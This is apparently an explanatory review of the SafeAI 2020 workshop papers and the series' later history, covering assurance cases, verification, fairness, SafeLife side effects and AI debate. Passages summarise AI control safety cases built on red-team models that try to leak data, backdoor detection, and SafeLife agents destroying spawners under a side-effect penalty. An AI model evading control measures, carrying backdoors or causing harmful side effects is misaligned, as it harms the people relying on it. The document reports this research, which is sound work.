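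| Stage | Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Complete | Scans come from all four models of MRI machine in UK hospitals | The training set contains scans from all four |
| Data | Balanced | There are enough examples of pedestrians pushing bicycles | Analysis shows that this group is not under-represented |
| Model | Performs well | Training treats mistaking an adult for a tree as worse than mistaking an adult for a child | Performance figures take account of which classes the model confuses |
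| Model | Robust | Accuracy is at least 0.98 with a lens scratch of up to 1 mm | Training images have artificial scratches, and test images come from scratched lenses |
| Verification | Comprehensive | A small change to any input does not change the result | A solver proves mathematical guarantees |

A five-stage process, from requirements to deployment, produces this evidence during development. While one team builds the model, a second, preferably independent, team checks the work. The checkers collect their own test data, look for rare and difficult cases, and withhold the data from the developers until the model is final. The developers log every change and the reason for it. This is ordinary practice in software engineering, but Picardi and colleagues say most machine learning projects lack it.

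An argument can make weak evidence look strong, and some of the paper's examples are open to this objection. A training set can contain scans from all four MRI machines even if it has ten thousand from three of them and only five from the fourth. The requirement about small changes cannot hold for every input, because a classifier with more than one possible answer must have borderline cases where a tiny change alters the result. The 0.98 figure for scratched lenses also needs a justification based on the hazards, since two errors in a hundred could be harmless or deadly depending on what is in view.

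Picardi and colleagues address this problem with confidence arguments. They say the case would lack the necessary clarity and completeness without these arguments, and they require one for the verification evidence too. This is a reasonable but partial solution. The pattern shows a reviewer where to ask how many scans came from the fourth machine, but the reviewer still has to ask and be able to reject the answer. Picardi and colleagues also describe deriving the requirements as an open challenge. They were still evaluating the process with industrial partners, so they had no results on whether it makes components safer.

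### Estimating how often a network breaks a rule

Picardi and colleagues let the assurance team choose between testing and formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property. *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, a poster by Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), combined the two for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next, so its response to an input can depend on what came before.

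Vengertsev and Sherman describe the network as a labelled transition system, a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with the input that causes the move. They write the safety properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this always holds" or "this eventually happens". A state property concerns a single moment, while a temporal property concerns a sequence of moments. For an insulin pump, "the dose is below the limit" would be a state property, and "after a low glucose reading, the dose stays at zero until glucose recovers" would be a temporal one.

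Checking every possible sequence soon becomes impossible. With 50 possible characters, there are almost 10¹⁷ sequences of ten. The Monte Carlo method instead draws states or sequences at random, checks the property on each and uses the share that pass as an estimate. For independent samples, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number that is always sufficient:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

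Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Estimating to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, however many sequences are possible. Estimating to within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many.

Vengertsev and Sherman tried the approach on two networks that predict the next character in a text. Checking state properties usually required analysing only a small fraction of the model, but checking temporal properties required analysing up to 20% of the computations. The networks also did worse on temporal properties. According to the workshop slides, Vengertsev and Sherman concluded that neither network satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe. The 20% figure does not necessarily apply to larger networks, because the formula does not depend on the number of possible sequences.

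The method can show that a network breaks a rule and put a statistical limit on how often it does so, but it cannot prove that the network never breaks the rule. Like the braking-distance bound, this limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples.

### Checking a system after it has gone into use

A product can behave differently from its verified design. In *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta therefore proposed to work backwards from recordings of a system in use. Their example is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose, predicts its level 30 minutes ahead and sets the flow of insulin. They treat glucose below 60 mg/dl or above 180 mg/dl as dangerous.

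They represent such a system as a hybrid automaton, which has a few distinct modes, equations for how quantities change within each mode, and conditions for switching between modes. The method builds one from the recordings in four steps:

1. It looks for abrupt changes in the data that might mark a switch.
2. It groups similar switches together.
3. It estimates the conditions for switching and the insulin setting after each switch.
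4. It fits equations to the data within each mode.

A standard tool then calculates the learned automaton's *reach set*, all the states it could enter, and compares it with the reach set of the manufacturer's design. Lamrani and colleagues count the system as safe if the learned set contains the design's whole set and no dangerous states. They count it as unsafe if the learned set overlaps with the dangerous states by more than the method's margin of error. A smaller overlap is inconclusive, because the learned model may be slightly wrong. The result is also inconclusive if the learned set covers only part of the design's set, since the system may have changed or the recordings may have missed something.

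In the test, the method first cut the recording into twelve segments and then worked out that they belonged to only three modes, as in the design. It recovered the design's formula for insulin in one mode, 0.5*G* + 44.75, where *G* is the glucose level. For glucose itself it found

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -XG - 0.03G + 2.9$$

where *X* is the concentration of insulin in the tissue. If *X* is zero, glucose settles at 2.9/0.03, or about 97 mg/dl, which is well within the safe range.

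Lamrani and colleagues write in the abstract that they found a clear safety violation, but they report none in their evaluation, where they describe the difference between the two reach sets as minimal. Part of the overlap is only "almost complete", which would be inconclusive under their own scheme. The test was also easier than real use, because although the glucose readings and meal records came from a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a simulator supplied the insulin signals, for a single patient.

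The word "guarantee" in the paper should be read with caution, because the two definite verdicts depend on a margin of error that Lamrani and colleagues estimate by comparing the learned model with further recordings. They leave formal guarantees to future work. They also assume that the recordings contain no noise and that the manufacturer has proved the design safe. They suggest using the method on MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Operators could have discovered from a learned model that this mode existed. But false sensor readings set off MCAS in both fatal crashes, and a method that assumes its recordings are accurate would need some other way to detect such errors. *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), a journal paper by the same team,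 reports that the computation for a later version grows in proportion to the length of the recording and to the square of the number of variables.

Two other posters put limits on a system while it learns, which could leave less to check afterwards. Bharat Prakash and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, to follow constraints written in structured language. Saying what an agent must not do is often easier than designing a reward that discourages it. Lifeng Liu and colleagues proposed continuous learning for automated driving within constraints drawn from first principles. Picardi and colleagues, by contrast, did not expect safety-critical systems to use models that keep learning in operation.

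### Guidance and standards since 2020

In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, the preprint of another SafeAI poster, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019) complained that automotive safety standards had not caught up with machine learning, then sorted existing techniques by the safety strategy each could serve. A CMU course on machine learning in production assigns the paper as reading in its *Safety* slides.

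Within a year, the York group had turned its approach into full guidance, published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The five authors from the SafeAI paper wrote it with Yan Jia, and like that paper it combines argument patterns with a process that supplies the evidence. AMLAS very probably developed from the same work, though the shared authors and structure do not show how much came from the SafeAI paper and how much from the group's other papers. The work later appeared in an engineering journal as *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025).

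Standards bodies have moved more slowly. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that centers on the safety argument, was still forthcoming when Smith and colleagues wrote. It appeared in April 2020. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers assurance arguments for AI, but as a "publicly available specification" it ranks below a full international standard. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works with people. The guidance covers only models that do not learn in operation. The agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025.

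Assurance cases have also spread to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The missing specification is a bigger problem for these models because they have no single task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve.

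Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) worked out an example of the second in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*. They argue that a hypothetical AI agent working inside a company will not leak confidential data, using evidence from a test in which a team deliberately builds models that try to leak it. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the team made the models try as hard and as skilfully as they could. A developer would have to support that claim separately, much as Picardi and colleagues ask for a confidence argument behind each piece of evidence.

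## How the themes differed from the 2019 edition

SafeAI 2020 added sessions on assurance cases, fairness and uncertainty, and dropped the 2019 sessions on automated driving and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The papers support only part of the shift that the session titles suggest, from automated driving and AGI towards fairness and assurance cases.

The first SafeAI took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. According to Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop received 33 submissions and accepted 12 full papers and 10 short ones. They give an acceptance rate of 39%, although 12 out of 33 is 36%. Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave a keynote on assured autonomy, and Francesca Rossi of IBM gave one on "ethically bounded" AI.

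Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research won the best paper award for a paper on detecting backdoors in neural networks, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (*SafeAI Workshop*, 2019). A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker planted during training.

| Session | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe Planning and Operation of Autonomous Systems | Adversarial Machine Learning |
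| 2 | New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety | Assurance Cases for AI-based Systems |
| 3 | Safety in Automated Driving | Considerations for the AI Safety Landscape |
| 4 | Safety-Related AI Requirements and Characteristics | Fairness and Bias |
| 5 | Adversarial Machine Learning | Uncertainty and Safe AI |

The call for papers explains little of this change. SafeAI asked the same eight questions and listed nearly the same topics in both years, and neither call mentioned fairness or discrimination. The main addition in 2020 was a category of position papers for the AI Safety Landscape, which accounts for the third session.

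### Counting papers instead of sessions

The table below counts papers by subject, using dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* listing, its 2020 listing, and the programmes for 2021 and 2023. Each paper is classified by its title, or by its session if the title is unclear. A paper with two subjects counts twice, and many papers fit none of the five themes. Classifying borderline papers differently could change some of the counts by one or two.

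| Theme | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty and out-of-distribution inputs | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Automated driving | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Attacks on models, and defences | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Alignment, side effects and general AI | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All papers | 22 | 24 | 24 | 28 |

The 2020 workshop had no session on driving, but the number of papers on the subject fell by less than half, and one of them, PURSS, shared the best paper award. The proceedings contained two papers on attacks, down from four in 2019, but the programme included two more items on robustness to attack whose authors kept them out of the proceedings. Papers on assurance and verification rose from about two to five. Fairness and uncertainty were new subjects.

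### Fairness when information costs money

Most research on fairness assumes that a decision-maker has all the relevant information about a person. In *Fair enough*, Bakker, Valdés and colleagues (2020) studied decisions in which more information is available at a price. A doctor, for example, starts with a few symptoms and orders tests until the diagnosis is clear enough. In the thesis *Towards Fair Budget-Constrained Machine Learning*, co-author Tu (2020) compares this to a court that hears witnesses until it can reach a verdict.

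The method uses a classifier that updates its probability after each new piece of information and stops when it is confident enough. If its probabilities are calibrated and it stops at 90% confidence for everyone, then in each group about one decision in ten will be wrong. The money saved on easy cases pays for more information about hard ones. Tu notes that people from groups with little data often face a higher risk of error, so more of the budget tends to go to them.

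Two groups can have the same error rate and still be harmed unequally. Suppose half the people in one group and a fifth of those in another have a disease, and testing always stops when the probability of disease is exactly 10% or 90%. The doctor misdiagnoses 10% of each group, but misses 10% of the sick people in the first and 44% in the second, because most of the errors in the second group are missed cases. Bakker and colleagues therefore added a version with different thresholds for each group, which can equalise either the rate of missed cases or the rate of false alarms.

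The method worked in tests on two public datasets. Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) presented the work as *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* at a conference on AI, ethics and society. In their poster, they emphasise a guarantee that each person can expect an equally accurate prediction, which ordinary group statistics do not ensure.

The guarantee depends on calibration within each group, which is hardest to check for small groups. It also fails if the available tests run out before the classifier reaches the threshold. People who are harder to classify have to take more tests or disclose more about themselves, and whether that is fair depends on the test. A second blood sample is a small burden, but a longer investigation by a welfare office may not be.

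The other fairness papers dealt with models that already have all their data. Dimanov and colleagues found that methods for explaining a model's decisions can miss its unfairness. Serna and colleagues examined discrimination in face recognition systems based on deep learning, and Kim and Cho proposed a way to learn fairer representations of data.

### Generality, capability and control

In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues presented *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, which covered the properties of AI systems that matter for safety. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) tried to measure three of these properties in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*. They thought that discussions of powerful AI often treat "intelligence" as a single quantity, although a system can be very capable at one task and useless at others.

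They start with a curve of an agent's success rate against the difficulty of its tasks. **Capability** is the area under the curve. Unlike an average score, it does not fall when an examiner adds tasks that the agent cannot solve. **Generality** is the steepness of the curve's decline. If two agents have equal capability, the one with the steeper decline is more general because it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, while the other fails even on some easy tasks. **Control** is the predictability of the agent's path, which they calculate from the entropy, or spread, of the states it visits.

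Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate the definitions with an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a pit. The difficulty of a grid is the probability that a random walk fails to reach the goal. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is less general. They argue that more control means less risk, because an agent that wanders less is less likely to fall into a pit.

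That argument is weaker than it seems because control is measured only on grids where the agent is almost certain to succeed. An agent that has fallen into a pit cannot succeed, so the risk of falling into one on those grids is small by definition. An agent could score well on control and still walk into a pit on every other grid. Separating capability from generality is more useful because it gives evaluators a reason to report where a system fails as well as how often.

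In the session's other paper, Vahid Behzadan and Ibrahim Baggili looked at what happens after an accident. They used "AI forensics" to mean the technical investigation of AI failures to a standard that a court could accept. A forensic investigator would have to find out why a system was unsafe, whereas an assurance case sets out why it should be safe before it is used.

### Alignment research moves to the posters

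The 2019 session on AGI had two papers, one on aligning an AI system from end to end and one on what neuropsychology could offer AI safety. Other sessions also covered long-term problems, including a paper on interrupting an autonomous system safely and a talk by Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI on why an AGI perhaps should not have a utility function. In 2020 this kind of research appeared mostly as posters, including two of the workshop's most substantial papers, one on side effects and one on debate.

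#### SafeLife: a test for side effects

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. Researchers had mostly studied side effects in small, hand-designed grids, where a method can succeed by fitting the few examples. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that can stay still, oscillate or spread.

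The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn nothing, but many are fragile. The environment tests whether the agent leaves them alone without being rewarded for it.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the board for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and do the same with a copy on which the agent never acted. They then compare how often each cell was alive in the two runs. The score is the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one pattern into the other by moving cells. Moving a cell *d* squares counts as tanh(*d*/5) units of work, so one square counts as 0.20 and five squares as 0.76. Creating or destroying a cell counts as 1.

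The untouched copy is needed because the board also changes by itself, and a comparison with the starting position would count those changes as the agent's effects. Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but by this standard a driver who lets go of the steering wheel has no effect, even if the car then crashes.

Agents trained only to earn points completed 76% of the possible work on removal tasks and 48% on creation tasks. Their damage to green patterns was 0.27 and 0.35 respectively, on a scale where zero means no damage. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalized agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A medium penalty reduced damage to 0.19 and 0.21, but also reduced completed work to 70% and 42%. Stronger penalties made the agents increasingly passive.

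The penalty did much worse on boards with *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. In removal tasks, a mild penalty raised the disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed the spawners to keep the board as it had been. An agent that tries to prevent all change can evidently do more harm than one that ignores side effects. In a navigation task, an even weaker penalty cut the share of agents that reached the exit from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage.

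Better methods soon followed. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's penalty signal to train a separate safety agent that could generalise across tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from changing how well it could pursue some other goal. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected this approach to need more research before it could handle an environment as large as SafeLife. At SafeAI 2021, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a poster on side effects and "agent indicators" with experiments in SafeLife.

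*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still used SafeLife to test side effects, but there is little sign of new work on SafeLife in 2025 or 2026. It now seems to matter more for the history of the problem than as a current benchmark.

#### When does debate reward the truth?

People cannot easily judge an AI system's answer to a question they do not understand. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate their answers in front of a human judge. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) asked when the winning answer would be the true one.

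In Kovařík and Carey's model, two debaters who know all the facts choose their answers and then take turns to argue. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so game theory can predict how they will play. The simplest version is *feature debate*, in which each argument truthfully reveals one fact about the world. This version leaves out lies because an opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. Each debater has *N* turns, and the judge updates their beliefs correctly on the revealed facts.

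If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With just one more fact, the error can be as large as possible. They describe three ways in which a debate can go wrong:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a building has passed all five of its inspections, but each debater has only three turns. The honest debater reveals three passes while the opponent talks about something else. If the judge thinks each remaining inspection is as likely to be a fail as a pass, the judge ends up giving the true answer a probability of only 25%.
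- **Unstable debates.** If the answer depends on whether the number of passes is odd or even, the last unknown inspection can always reverse it. The judge may stay undecided until the end or keep siding with whoever spoke last.
- **Distracting evidence.** A dishonest debater can raise a problem that takes the honest one several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like questionnaire replies from unconnected people. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, so the speaking order doesn't affect the result. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result.

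If reversing the order of the speakers changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A developer could test for this without knowing the right answer, although a stable result may still be wrong.

The failures apply to a weaker form of debate than Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed. In feature debate, debaters cannot commit to a general claim, such as "this patch is the dog's ear", and defend it when the opponent challenges a detail. Kovařík and Carey thought such commitments were probably critical to debate's success. Their judge also ignores the fact that debaters choose their evidence to win.

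Experiments with people have since given mixed results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) cites two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, which found that AI debate helped people assess controversial claims. Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out the effect described in the citing paper's title, because its debaters argue equally well for any answer. An advantage for sincere debaters would favour the truth only where their beliefs are correct. Researchers are still studying debate, and there is no general answer yet to the question in Kovařík and Carey's title.

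Carey was also lead author on the poster "The Incentives that Shape Behavior", about which parts of an agent's surroundings it has a reason to respond to or control.

### Was it a trend?

Organisers build sessions from accepted papers, so a session can appear or disappear because of two or three papers. Only two of the three papers in the fairness session were about fairness. The third was about explaining a system's answers to questions about images, and the workshop's other two fairness papers were posters. The two in the session shared an author, Adrian Weller, so they are not independent signs of growing interest.

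The numbers are too small to be conclusive. If four fairness papers were distributed at random among the 46 papers from 2019 and 2020, all four would fall in the same year about one time in nine. The 2021 programme is better evidence. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists no fairness session and no paper with fairness in its title. By then, fairness researchers had other places to publish, including the conference that accepted Bakker's later paper.

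Alignment had a session again in 2021, "Safe Autonomous Agents", with papers on side effects and on agents that can modify themselves. Driving still had three papers. One evaluated the "crash prediction networks" that some of its authors had proposed at SafeAI 2019.

Uncertainty is the only new theme of 2020 that clearly lasted. It had four papers again in 2021, including one co-written by Maximilian Henne and Karsten Roscher, who had shared the best paper award in 2020, and it appeared in a session title in 2023. Attacks on models seemed to be in decline in 2020 but were the largest of the five themes by 2023.

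### The later editions

The fourth SafeAI took place online from 28 February to 1 March 2022 (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The fifth met in Washington, DC, on 13 and 14 February 2023. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 48 submissions, 17 full papers and 11 posters in nine sessions. AGI also returned to the main programme, with a panel on AGI and alignment featuring Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg.

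The series does not seem to have met at AAAI after 2023. In October 2024 the SafeAI website still showed the call for the 2023 edition. None of the 2023 chairs co-wrote the AAAI-24 workshop report by Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues, though this is weak evidence, because not every organiser contributes to such reports. AAAI held a workshop on AI safety in March 2025, but MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, calls it "Datasets and Evaluators for AI Safety" rather than SafeAI.

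The organisers continued the sister series, AISafety, at the IJCAI conference. All eight chairs of SafeAI 2023 helped edit *AISafety-SafeRL 2023* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2023), from a joint workshop in Macau in August 2023, and AISafety met again in South Korea in August 2024. Another workshop called SafeAI took place in 2025 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. Its topics included the hijacking of AI agents. It shares a name and some subjects with the AAAI series but has no other connection to it.
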